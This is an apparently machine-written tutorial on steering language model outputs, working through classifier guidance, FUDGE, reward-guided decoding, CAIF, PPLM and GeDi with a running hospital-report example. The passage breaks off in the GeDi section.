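# Steering language model outputs with classifier guidance, unlikelihood training and reranking

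## How a language model chooses words and where its output can be steered

Controllable text generation is the task of getting a language model to write text with a chosen property, such as being polite, free of insults, easy to read or about football. Without this control, a model writes a plausible continuation of its input, which often lacks the chosen property. In *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) require any method to produce output that meets the condition and is also fluent, helpful and varied. Their example of failing the second requirement is the gardening advice "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", which is on topic but ungrammatical. The first requirement is easy to meet alone, since a program that answers every question with "Thank you" is always polite.

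Most people who want polite text ask for it in the prompt, and often that is enough. But *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, warns that slight changes in a prompt's wording can change the results considerably. The alternative is to work on the model's probabilities or its finished outputs, which requires some knowledge of how a model picks a word.

### From logits to words

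A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and it comes from a fixed vocabulary that often has more than 100,000 entries, according to Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. At each step the model takes the prefix, meaning the text so far, and computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

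P(token i) = exp(logit i) / Σ exp(logit j)

In an invented example, a hospital assistant writes up results for patients, and the prefix is "The scan shows a". The vocabulary has only four words, each a single token, to keep the arithmetic short. The logits are 2.30 for *hematoma*, 1.79 for *bruise*, 1.10 for *fracture* and 0 for *break*. Their exponentials are about 10, 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. Dividing each by 20 gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

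Adding the same number to all four logits would leave their probabilities unchanged, because every exponential would be multiplied by the same factor. Adding 0.69 to the logit of *bruise* alone would double its exponential from 6 to 12 and raise its probability to 12/26, or 0.46. Adding numbers to individual logits can therefore steer the text.

The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each one conditional on the prefix before it:

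P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The model supplies the probabilities, and a separate procedure, the decoding method, uses them to choose a token. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step, so the assistant writes *hematoma* every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the assistant writes *hematoma* in half the reports and *break* in one in twenty.

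Several adjustments make sampling less random. Temperature divides all the logits by a number before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the weights 10, 6, 3 and 1 become 100, 36, 9 and 1, and the probability of *hematoma* rises to 0.68. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities, so with k = 2, *hematoma* has probability 0.625 and *bruise* 0.375. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, that set is *hematoma*, *bruise* and *fracture*. Both cut-offs remove *break*, arguably the plainest word of the four, so no later step can choose it.

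Beam search looks more than one token ahead by keeping a fixed number of partial texts. At each step it extends each of them with every token in the vocabulary, scores the results by their total probability, and keeps the best ones. Suppose the assistant keeps two, and after the first step it holds *hematoma* (0.50) and *bruise* (0.30). After *hematoma*, the model gives *in* a probability of 0.40, *near* 0.35 and *on* 0.25. After *bruise*, it gives *on* 0.90 and *near* 0.10. The best two continuations are then "bruise on", at 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and "hematoma in", at 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. Greedy search would have chosen *hematoma* at the first step and missed the more probable phrase. In practice, programs add log-probabilities, because the product of several hundred small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store. If beam search keeps only one partial text, it is the same as greedy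 search.

Beam search is not guaranteed to find the most probable text, even with a wide beam, and that text may be poor anyway. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found that when a model of that period used greedy decoding, on average 43% of the word sequences they counted in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Wang and colleagues consider beam search a good fit for translation and summarisation, where output length is fairly predictable, but a poorer fit for dialogue and stories. Beam search also tends to return similar candidates.

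### The target distribution

A label is the property the output should have, and a classifier is a model that takes a text and returns the probability that the text has the label. For the hospital assistant, the label is "plain language". Its classifier takes the prefix and a candidate next word and returns the probability that the finished report will be in plain language, which is 0.1 for *hematoma*, 0.8 for *bruise*, 0.4 for *fracture* and 0.9 for *break*.

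| Next word | Probability from the model | Chance of a plain-language result |
|---|---|---|
| hematoma | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| bruise | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| fracture | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| break | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The classifier gives its highest score to the word to which the model gives the lowest probability. Neither column reflects what the scan shows. *Hematoma* and *bruise* describe roughly the same injury, as do *fracture* and *break*, but a method that moves probability from *fracture* to *bruise* changes the diagnosis as well as the reading level.

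The shared goal of the methods that steer with a classifier is to draw texts from the model's own distribution, restricted to those that have the label. Bayes' rule gives that distribution:

P(text | label) ∝ P(text) × P(label | text)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right side by P(label), the share of all the model's texts that have the label, gives true probabilities. The first factor on the right comes from the generator, the language model that writes the text, and the second comes from the classifier. If two texts are equally likely to count as plain, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same. This is useful because steering then changes the label and as little else as possible. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) gives the example of translating from Spanish, where there is no point in producing formal English that loses the Spanish meaning.

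Rejection sampling is a simple procedure that draws from exactly this distribution. It generates a complete text, gets a probability from the classifier, and keeps the text with that probability. Otherwise, it discards the text and starts again. If the hospital assistant writes 1,000 reports, about 500 say *hematoma*, and 50 of those are kept. Of the 300 that say *bruise*, 240 are kept, as are 60 of the 150 with *fracture* and 45 of the 50 with *break*. Of the 395 reports kept, 61% say *bruise*, up from 30% of the original 1,000. This method doesn't require retraining the model or changing its logits, and the classifier is the only possible source of error.

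This method wastes drafts. If a fraction Z of them survives, each accepted text takes 1/Z drafts on average. Lipkin and colleagues give this formula for a sampler that draws single tokens, and it also holds for whole texts. The hospital assistant needs about 2.5 drafts per report, but a label that only one text in a thousand has would take an average of a thousand complete texts for each one kept. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that nothing guarantees a valid sample within any given number of tries. Unfortunately, steering matters most for rare labels, since a model that already wrote plainly would not need it.

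Recent work has reduced the computation needed for exact sampling under strict yes-or-no rules, such as requiring a valid database query. Lipkin and colleagues' sampler never redraws a token it has already rejected at a given step. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) rules out whole prefixes, including some that it has not yet seen fail. Both methods depend on recognizing when no continuation of a partial text can satisfy the rule. Yang and Klein note that formality and topic are different because no single word determines them. The same is true of plain language, since a report containing *hematoma* can still be plain if the next few words explain the term.

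### Where to intervene

Methods that need less compute approximate the target distribution or one close to it. They can act on the model's weights, each decoding step, or the finished candidates.

Changing the weights requires access to training. The usual method is to fine-tune the model on text that has the label, after which generation takes no more compute than before. Yang and Klein object that fine-tuning data differs from the model's original output in many ways besides the label, and the model learns those differences too. Fine-tuning may also require a separate training run for every label. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) add in *DIRECTOR* that standard language-model training can use only good examples, so it can't make use of texts marked as toxic. One way to use bad examples is unlikelihood training, which penalises the model for giving probability to rejected words.

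Intervening at each decoding step requires access to the generator's logits, but no training of the generator. A classifier scores the possible next tokens, and the program combines those scores with the generator's own before picking one. In Yang and Klein's method, the classifier must use the same tokenization as the generator, and an operator can later switch to a larger generator if it also uses that tokenization. The classifier's task is hard because it must judge a text before it has been written. It also has to run at every step, possibly for many candidate tokens. Customers can't use this approach when a company sells access to a model but returns only text.

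Reranking needs only several complete outputs from the generator. A classifier scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Because the outputs are complete, the classifier can score the whole text, which is what its label describes. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) separates algorithms that call a model many times from those that choose tokens, and identifies cost as a critical factor for the first group.

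Reranking differs from rejection sampling in that a reranker always returns its best candidate, however poor, although some papers, including Arora and colleagues', treat the two terms as synonyms. Reranking can therefore help only if some of the candidates are good, as Arora and colleagues point out. If the hospital assistant samples four reports, the chance that none of them says *bruise* or *break* is 0.65⁴, or about 18%.

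These approaches overlap. Arora and colleagues' system trains a classifier as part of the generator and uses it at every decoding step, so it needs both training access and logits.

### Measuring the damage

A classifier can check whether the label is there. To check whether the text has suffered, researchers have mostly relied on two rough measures. Perplexity is how surprising a text is to a language model:

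perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that text. Lower values usually count as more fluent, but in the hospital report *hematoma* contributes 1/0.50 = 2 and *break* contributes 1/0.05 = 20, so a successful switch to the plainer word looks like a loss of fluency. Perplexity also depends on which model does the scoring. When Yang and Klein had models complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, the unsteered generator's lines had an average perplexity of 44.3 and Shakespeare's own had 333.8, because the scoring model gave higher probabilities to modern English.

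Generation F1, a common metric in dialogue research, measures the word overlap between a generated reply and one written by a human. It is the harmonic mean of the share of generated words that appear in the human reply and the share of the human reply's words that appear in the generated one. Against the reference "You bruised your arm, nothing worse", the reply "The scan shows a bruise" scores zero, though a patient would learn much the same from either. Scores are generally low. In Arora and colleagues' tests of toxicity and contradiction, every system scored between 0.15 and 0.18 on conversations from ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot competition. *What makes a good conversation?*, a 2019 paper by See, Roller and colleagues, cites earlier findings that word overlap has little or no correlation with human judgement in dialogue. A sharp drop in F1 probably indicates that something has broken, but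 a gap of 0.005 between two systems means very little.

### Where the methods came from

Most of these ideas predate large language models. Reranking has roots in speech recognition. In 1989 Chow and Schwartz, in *The N-Best Algorithm*, had a recogniser list its N most likely sentences using fast models, so that slower models that used more information could rescore them. Without a grammar, the correct sentence was missing from the list about 20% of the time. Collins and Koo, in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing* (2005), applied the idea to grammatical analysis and suggested it for text generation too. Steering at each step began as weighted decoding, which adds bonuses to the log-probabilities of chosen words. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, built it into a poetry program with sliders for alliteration, sentiment and cursing. See and colleagues found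 that weighted decoding could act only on features of single words, and that extreme weights produced nonsense. By then researchers were also replacing the word lists with classifiers, as *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) did in one of its baselines. The name "classifier guidance" became popular through image generation. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used the gradient of an image classifier to nudge a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step; they credited earlier papers with the technique. A stronger push produced more convincing pictures but less variety. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, wrote the strength of that push as an exponent on the classifier's probability, and the same exponent works for text.

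## Adding a classifier's scores to the token logits

The target distribution covers whole texts, but a generator picks one token at a time. Classifier guidance therefore applies Bayes' rule to each pick. For a token x that could follow the prefix, the rule is

P(x | prefix, label) = P(x | prefix) × P(label | prefix, x) / P(label | prefix)

The first factor is the generator's ordinary next-token probability. The second is the chance that the finished text will have the label if x comes next. The denominator is the same for every x, so a program can leave it out and rescale the products until they add up to 1:

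P(x | prefix, label) ∝ P(x | prefix) × P(label | prefix, x)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition to the logits:

new logit of x = old logit of x + log P(label | prefix, x)

The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the classifier can lower a logit but never raise it. A token's logit stays the same if the token is certain to lead to the label, and falls by 2.30 if the probability is 0.1.

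In the hospital example, *hematoma* drops from 2.30 to 0, *bruise* from 1.79 to 1.57, *fracture* from 1.10 to 0.18 and *break* from 0 to −0.11. The exponentials are 1, 4.8, 1.2 and 0.9, which add up to 7.9, so the new probabilities are 0.13, 0.61, 0.15 and 0.11. Multiplying the probabilities directly and dividing by the sum of the products, 0.395, gives the same result. Rejection sampling gave the same proportions, but guidance doesn't discard any reports.

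The diagnoses also shift, with the combined probability of the two words for a broken bone rising from 0.20 to 0.27. This generator's reports about broken bones are plain more often than its reports about bruises, so any method that selects for plainness will also favor reports about broken bones. A real assistant would have the scan results in its prompt, which should make the wrong injury improbable from the start.

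### Guidance strength

Most programs multiply the classifier's log-probability by a number w, the guidance strength, before adding it. This is the same as raising the classifier's probability to the power w:

P(x | prefix) × P(label | prefix, x)^w

| Next word | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hematoma | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| bruise | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| fracture | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
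| break | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

At strength 2, the products add up to 0.2615 before rescaling. Raising the strength shifts more probability to the classifier's top choice, but only slowly when two scores are close. *Break* doesn't overtake *bruise* until the strength passes 15.

Only a strength of 1 follows from Bayes' rule. Yang and Klein note that other values are easy to implement but depart from their factorization. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, call the exponent ad hoc. The classifier's 0.8 for *bruise* means that eight in ten finished reports that start this way are plain. If the hospital checked every finished report twice with a reliable check and kept those that passed both times, the second check would remove nothing and the share kept would stay at 0.8. Strength 2 instead uses 0.8² = 0.64. Two unreliable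 checks would give 0.64 only if every possible continuation had the same 0.8 chance of passing.

Negative strengths push the model away from a label. Dekoninck and colleagues, for example, subtract a detector of machine-written text from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, at strength 4. Negative strengths have a similar problem. If the hospital wanted technical reports for its surgeons, Bayes' rule would multiply by 1 − P(plain) and give *hematoma* a probability of 0.74, but a strength of −1 divides by P(plain) and gives it 0.86.

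In practice people tune the strength anyway, and it can help a lot. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025), in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, steered Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model than those in the early experiments, toward Japanese that beginners could follow. They mixed the two sets of logits as λ × classifier + (1 − λ) × generator. Setting λ = 0.8 is equivalent to a strength of 4 followed by a temperature of 5, so raising λ also flattens the generator's own preferences. In simulated conversations, the share of words above the learner's level was 15.7% with a basic prompt, 13.3% at λ = 0.8 and 11.9% at 0.9, while perplexity rose from 4.62 to 5.13 and 5.23. Above 0.9, fluency fell sharply. Jin and colleagues suspect that the text stayed fluent until then because they allowed only the generator's 50 most probable tokens. That seems right, since at 0.9 the formula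 divides the generator's logits by ten, leaving mainly the cut-off to exclude unlikely tokens. In a study with six students, the share of replies they could understand rose from 39.4% with prompting to 83.3% at λ = 0.8.

### Training on every prefix

This requires a classifier that can predict from a partial report, such as "The scan shows a bruise", whether the finished report will have the label. Yang and Klein call this classifier a future discriminator, and their method, FUDGE, is short for "Future Discriminators for Generation". Earlier weighted decoding methods used classifiers to predict whether the text already had the label or would have it after the next word.

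The training data can be ordinary labelled texts. FUDGE cuts each text after every token and gives every piece the label of the whole. "The scan shows a bruise on your arm", labelled plain, becomes eight examples, from "The" to the full sentence. A technical report that begins "The scan shows a hematoma" produces the first four prefixes again with the opposite label. When a prefix has both labels, the usual training loss is lowest if the classifier predicts the proportion of texts with that prefix that are plain. If 40% of the training texts that begin "The scan shows a" are plain, the best prediction for that prefix is 0.4.

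To write a token, the program takes the generator's 200 most probable candidates, appends each one to the prefix, runs the classifier on the 200 results, adds the classifier's log-probabilities to the candidates' logits and samples. Yang and Klein limited the computation by using small recurrent networks as classifiers, and later work found ways to score the candidates with less computation. Every token outside the top 200 gets a probability of zero, however well it would suit the label. FUDGE can't guarantee the label, both because of this cut-off and because the classifier makes errors. Dekoninck and colleagues avoid the cut-off by giving the remaining tokens the classifier's score for the prefix alone.

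The cut-off seems to do little harm. In Yang and Klein's topic experiment, success was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400. Perplexity was 48.9, 40.7 and 49.4, but it varied so much between texts that these numbers show no trend.

Predicting ahead lets the program prepare for a later word. In one poetry test, the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have rhymed too early, so the program wrote "pretty" first, and the line ended with "That's pretty clear."

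### Several labels at once

FUDGE combines labels by adding one log-probability per classifier to the logits. This multiplies the classifiers' probabilities, which is correct only if the labels are independent given the prefix.

Suppose the hospital wants its reports to be both plain and short. After *hematoma*, the chance of a plain report is 0.1, because the generator occasionally goes on to explain the word. If the chance of a short report is 0.5, adding the logs amounts to multiplying the two probabilities, which puts the chance of both at 0.05. But if explaining *hematoma* always makes the report too long, the true chance is zero. The error comes from the unwritten part of the text, where the explanation needed to make the report plain also makes it longer.

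Yang and Klein assume independence in all three of their experiments. For poetry, they treat metre, rhyme and sentence endings as independent of each other. For topics, they treat individual words as independent, though they concede that this assumption may be imperfect. For translation, they assume that formality is independent of what the Spanish sentence means.

### FUDGE's three experiments

In the first experiment, the system was given the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had to complete the couplet. The second line had to be in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, alternately unstressed and stressed), rhyme with the first, and end a sentence. A rule-based program checked all three requirements. The generator was GPT-2 Medium. Yang and Klein trained the three classifiers on 10 million texts sampled from it, and those texts contained essentially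 no correct couplets.

FUDGE succeeded on 44% of the lines, compared with 21% for fine-tuning the generator and zero for both the unsteered generator and PPLM, which adjusts the generator's internal activations. FUDGE's perplexity was worse, at 70.9 against 55.8 for fine-tuning and 44.3 for the unsteered generator. An automatic grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44, the same as for fine-tuning. Some loss of quality is hard to avoid when a model almost never writes valid couplets on its own. Shakespeare passed the check only 45% of the time, mainly because the check was strict about rhymes and syllables, so FUDGE's similar score is not evidence that it writes couplets as well as he did.

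In the second experiment, the methods generated text about seven topics, such as space and politics, each defined by a list of words. Each method produced three 80-token samples for every pairing of a topic with one of 20 neutral openings, for a total of 420 texts. Yang and Klein counted how many different words from a second list of near-synonyms, which the methods had not received, appeared in the texts, because counting words from the original list would have rewarded a method for reciting it.

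| Method | Second-list words per text | Perplexity | Rated on topic, method vs FUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered generator | 0.22 | 37.1 | 16% vs 78% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.28 | 24.9 | 24% vs 76% |
| Weighted decoding | 0.14 | 33.8 | 49% vs 75% |
| PPLM | 0.48 | 43.1 | 45% vs 74% |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | 40.7 | – |

The human ratings are stronger evidence than the automatic count, on which FUDGE's lead over PPLM was only just significant (p = 0.04) and even FUDGE averaged less than one such word per text. Raters also found FUDGE slightly more fluent than PPLM, at 4.16 against 4.05 out of 5. The perplexity column is misleading. Fine-tuning has the lowest perplexity partly because its texts are repetitive. The 33.8 for weighted decoding looks acceptable, but perplexity was 7,802 when Yang and Klein scored the same texts with a different language model.

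Only this task had an adjustable strength, which represented the number of listed words that should appear later in the text. Raising it from 2 to 4 to 8 increased success from 0.49 to 0.59 to 0.76, and perplexity from 38.6 to 40.7 to 56.5.

In the third experiment, Yang and Klein used FUDGE to translate informal Spanish phone conversations into more formal English. The main measure was BLEU, which scores the overlap of word sequences with reference translations, in this case ones that people had rewritten to be fluent. A separate classifier scored formality from 0 to 1. With an off-the-shelf translation model, FUDGE raised BLEU from 16.98 to 17.96 and formality from 0.45 to 0.51. With a model fine-tuned on similar conversations, it raised BLEU only slightly, from 22.03 to 22.18, and formality from 0.41 to 0.48. Many of the edits only fixed capital letters or punctuation. These gains are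 small, but FUDGE kept to the source. Translating first and then passing the result through a rewriting model raised formality to 0.96 but cut BLEU to 7.87 because the rewriter lost the meaning.

### When guidance is exact

With a perfect future discriminator, picking tokens one by one gives exactly the target distribution over whole texts. Write V(prefix) for the share of the generator's own continuations of that prefix that end up with the label. At strength 1, the guided probability of each token is its original probability times V after the token, divided by V before it. For a text of three tokens, the product is

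P(x₁) × V(x₁)/V(start) × P(x₂ | x₁) × V(x₁x₂)/V(x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁x₂) × V(x₁x₂x₃)/V(x₁x₂)

Each V on top cancels with the same V underneath in the next step. For a text of any length, this leaves

P(text) × V(text) / V(start)

V(text) is P(label | text), and V(start) is P(label). By Bayes' rule, the result is P(text | label). *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) derives the same ratio for yes-or-no labels and shows that no other token-by-token rule produces this distribution.

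We can check this with the hospital's figures. After *bruise*, the generator still gives *on* a probability of 0.90 and *near* 0.10. Let V be 0.85 for "bruise on" and 0.35 for "bruise near". The first step gives *bruise* 0.61 and the second gives *on* 0.90 × 0.85 / 0.80 = 0.96, so "bruise on" has a probability of 0.58. Calculating it in one go also gives 0.27 × 0.85 / 0.395 = 0.58.

The cancellation works only under one condition. At each step the program rescales by the sum of its products, and that sum has to equal V(prefix):

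V(prefix) = Σ P(x | prefix) × V(prefix, x)

The value at a prefix must equal the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the generator's probabilities. Here 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.80, as required. True probabilities always meet this condition, which is known in reinforcement learning as a Bellman identity. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses it to train a scorer. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version in which any non-negative score for the finished text can replace the label's probability.

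A trained classifier might not meet this condition. Suppose it gives *bruise* 0.80 but gives both "bruise on" and "bruise near" 0.95. Multiplying the probabilities of *on* and *near* by 0.95 and then rescaling leaves them unchanged, so the higher scores have no effect. If the classifier had given *bruise* 0.95, the word's probability would have been 0.65 instead of 0.61. Such mismatches can compound over a long text.

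With a perfect discriminator, guided generation could take far less computation than rejection sampling. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy generator that writes a, b or c with equal probability, with the label "contains no c". For a text of 20 letters, rejection sampling needs about 3,300 complete drafts on average, because only (2/3)²⁰ of them pass. Rejecting each c as it is drawn takes about 30 letters in total. For realistic labels, computing the true V is usually intractable, so methods have to use a learned approximation.

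### Human text and the generator's own text

V describes what the generator would write next, but a classifier trained on human text learns what people would write next, which can be very different. Suppose people who write *hematoma* in a patient's report usually explain it, so 60% of those reports are plain. The generator rarely explains it, so only 10% of its reports with the word are plain. A classifier trained on the human reports gives *hematoma* 0.6. The guided probability of *hematoma* is then 0.47, ahead of *bruise* at 0.37, even though the generator's report will probably not be plain if it uses *hematoma*. The classifier's values are correct for human writers, so they average correctly over the next words that people choose, but not over the next words that the generator chooses.

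The remedy is to sample texts from the generator, label the finished texts with a classifier, and train the future discriminator on their prefixes. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity assumptions, FUDGE's training procedure then converges to a stationary point of the loss that measures distance from the true values. Yang and Klein trained their poetry and topic classifiers this way, on the generator's samples, but trained their formality classifier on human-written sentences.

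Meng and colleagues repeated the translation experiment with this change. They drew 80,000 translations from the off-the-shelf translator, labelled each one formal or not with FUDGE's formality classifier, and trained a new model on the prefixes. They also added a penalty for breaking the averaging condition. BLEU was about 21, against 17.96 for FUDGE, and formality was 0.52 to 0.54, against 0.51. They attribute the gain to matching the generator's distribution, which is plausible. However, their model also took the Spanish sentence as input, while FUDGE's classifier did not, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two explains the gain.

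If the generator almost never produces text with the label, sampling from it yields hardly any positive examples. To get more, Meng and colleagues steer the sampling with a partly trained model and then reweight the samples to correct for the steering.

### From classifiers to rewards

Recent work more often steers with a reward model, which gives a text a number for quality. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write the usual rule as

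P(x | prefix) × exp(w × reward(prefix, x))

This is classifier guidance with a different score. If the reward is log P(label | prefix, x), then exp(w × reward) is P(label | prefix, x)^w, and w is the guidance strength. The program adds w times the reward to each token's logit. Rewards of −2.30, −0.22, −0.92 and −0.11 for the hospital's four words would reproduce the table above. Adding 5 to each reward would give the same table, because softmax doesn't change when every logit shifts by the same amount.

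The exponential comes from a trade-off between raising the expected reward and staying close to the generator. The objective is the expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the original. The distribution over whole texts that maximises this objective is proportional to P(text) × exp(reward(text)/τ), so w equals 1/τ. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, use a reward of 0 for a correct answer to a maths problem and minus infinity for a wrong one. The exponential is then 1 or 0 whatever τ is, and the best distribution is P(text | correct). With a strict label like this, changing the strength should therefore make no difference.

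For a single token, Cohen and colleagues show that the exact addition to the logit is

log of the average of exp(reward/τ) over the generator's continuations

Many systems, including Mudgal and colleagues', use the average reward instead, which means taking logarithms before averaging rather than after. Suppose half the continuations of a prefix have a 0.99 chance of the label and half have a 0.01 chance. The average chance is 0.50, but averaging the logarithms and then taking the exponential gives 0.10, so this version penalizes prefixes with uncertain outcomes much more heavily. Mudgal and colleagues' rule is the exact solution to an objective defined token by token, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than the objective for whole texts. Chittepu and colleagues state that token-level methods do not match the exact distribution, because that would require summing over every possible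 continuation.

Models that predict reward also steer better when they are trained on unfinished text. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a value model that predicts the final reward from a prefix. They multiply the generator's probabilities for its top candidate tokens by exp(β × value), where β sets the steering strength. They tested this on small recent models with 100 prompts per benchmark and scored the results with a separate reward model. On prompts that test for harmful answers, Qwen3-1.7B scored −6.47 without steering. It scored −3.51 with ARGS, which applies a reward model for complete answers to fragments, and 12.99 with a value model trained to predict the final reward from every prefix, much as in FUDGE. On general instructions, ARGS did worse than no steering, scoring −9.57 against 1.81.

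Hu and colleagues did better still, with 16.25 and 5.53 on the two benchmarks, by loosening the training. Their loss requires only that the average of the predictions across a whole answer match its reward. It doesn't require a prefix's value to equal its average over the next tokens. A scorer that breaks the exactness condition can apparently still lead to higher rewards, although these scores don't show how far the text has drifted from the generator's own. Hu and colleagues also found that steering Qwen3 at only the 20% of steps where it was least certain sometimes matched or beat the version that its developers had trained to follow instructions.

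Rewards can be added together, like classifiers' log-probabilities. Chittepu and colleagues subtract a multiple of a harm score from a helpfulness score, and use a small set of prompts to choose the multiple that keeps average harm within a fixed budget. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the multiple was 0.6. Their guarantee about the budget applies to scoring complete answers, and they describe the token-by-token version as a heuristic.

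Cohen and colleagues don't use a scorer at generation time. They learn one fixed number for each token in the vocabulary and add it to that token's logit at every step, which needs only the logit-bias setting that some companies offer customers. The method improved results on maths and reasoning benchmarks, but it is exact only if the ideal correction is the same after every prefix, apart from a constant added to all the logits. The hospital, for example, would have to give *hematoma* the same penalty whether or not the report had already explained the word.

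## Ways to score every candidate token

FUDGE runs its classifier on 200 candidates for every token it generates. Scoring a whole vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 100,000 runs per step, or 20 million for a 200-token report. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) point out in *GeDi* that the amount of computation also depends on which direction the classifier reads in. A classifier that reads only from left to right can store its work on the prefix and process just the new token. One that reads in both directions must process the whole text again for each candidate, because a new last token changes how it represents the earlier ones. With 20 candidates at each of 200 steps, the classifier that reads in both directions would process 402,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 for the left-to-right one.

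### Ready-made classifiers

The simplest way to save computation is to score fewer candidates at fewer steps. *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* (Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues, 2022) does this with CAIF, a method that requires no training. CAIF runs an existing text classifier on the generator's 100 most probable tokens, multiplies the generator's and classifier's probabilities as in ordinary classifier guidance, and samples from the top 20. Such classifiers are easy to find. Sitdikov and colleagues counted about 10,000 text classifiers on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but only 23 language models conditioned on a topic.

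CAIF can also skip guidance at steps where the next token is nearly certain. It identifies these steps by their low entropy, which means the generator puts most of its probability on a few tokens. With an entropy threshold that left about half the steps unguided, CAIF controlled sentiment about as well on neutral prompts as with guidance at every step, and better on negative prompts.

To avoid toxic text, Sitdikov and colleagues apply a negative strength, usually −5, to the classifier's toxicity probability. If two candidates have toxicity probabilities of 0.01 and 0.10, a strength of −1 favors the first by ten to one, whereas Bayes' rule favors it by only 0.99 to 0.90. In their tests, negative strengths gave less toxic text and lower perplexity.

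The drawback is that CAIF gives classifiers fragments of text, while most ready-made classifiers were trained on complete texts. It is also slow on long texts because it can't reuse earlier computation. CAIF was faster than two rival methods, GeDi and DExperts, for texts of up to 20 tokens, but its running time grew more quickly than theirs as the texts got longer.

### Changing the generator's activations

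*Plug and Play Language Models*, or PPLM, doesn't score candidates separately. It changes the generator's internal activations before the generator computes its logits. For every token it has read, a transformer (the type of network used here) stores vectors called keys and values, which it uses to compute later tokens. If H stands for all these vectors and ΔH for the change that PPLM makes to them, one update is

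ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ

Here g is the gradient of log P(label | H + ΔH), which measures how a small change to each stored number would affect the classifier's log-probability. The step size is α, and dividing by a power of the gradient's length rescales the step. After 3 to 10 updates, the generator runs again with the altered vectors and produces new logits for the whole vocabulary.

The classifier is tiny. It can be a single layer with about 1,000 parameters per label that reads the generator's activations, or a list of topic words that needs no training. Unrestrained updates would soon produce text that satisfies the classifier but makes no sense. PPLM therefore also penalises the KL divergence from the original next-token distribution, and it samples from a blend of the two distributions:

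P(x) ∝ P_changed(x)^0.9 × P_original(x)^0.1

The first exponent usually lies between 0.8 and 0.95, and the two add up to 1.

The number of runs no longer depends on the size of the vocabulary, but each update needs a forward and a backward pass through the generator, usually the largest model in the system. The results can also be poor. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) generated 25 continuations for each of a set of harmless prompts and counted the prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The share was 52.0% for the unsteered GPT-2 Large and 51.8% with PPLM. Because PPLM was so slow, they tuned its settings on only twenty prompts, and better settings may exist.

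### Comparing two language models

GeDi reverses the classifier's task. A classifier reads a token and predicts the label, but GeDi's scoring model is given the label and predicts the token. Krause and colleagues trained one small language model on labelled texts, each beginning with a code for the label or its opposite. At each step the program runs this model once with each code. The two runs give every token in the vocabulary a probability under the label, P⁺, and a probability under its opposite, P⁻. Bayes' rule then gives

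odds of the label after x = odds before x × P⁺(x | prefix) / P⁻(x | prefix)

The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. The program has the odds before x from earlier steps.

Suppose the hospital trains such a model on plain and technical reports, and the odds are even after "The scan shows a".

| Next word | P⁺ (plain) | P⁻ (technical) | Chance of a plain report |
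|---|---|---|---|
| hematoma | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.1 |
| bruise | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.8 |
| fracture | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| break | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

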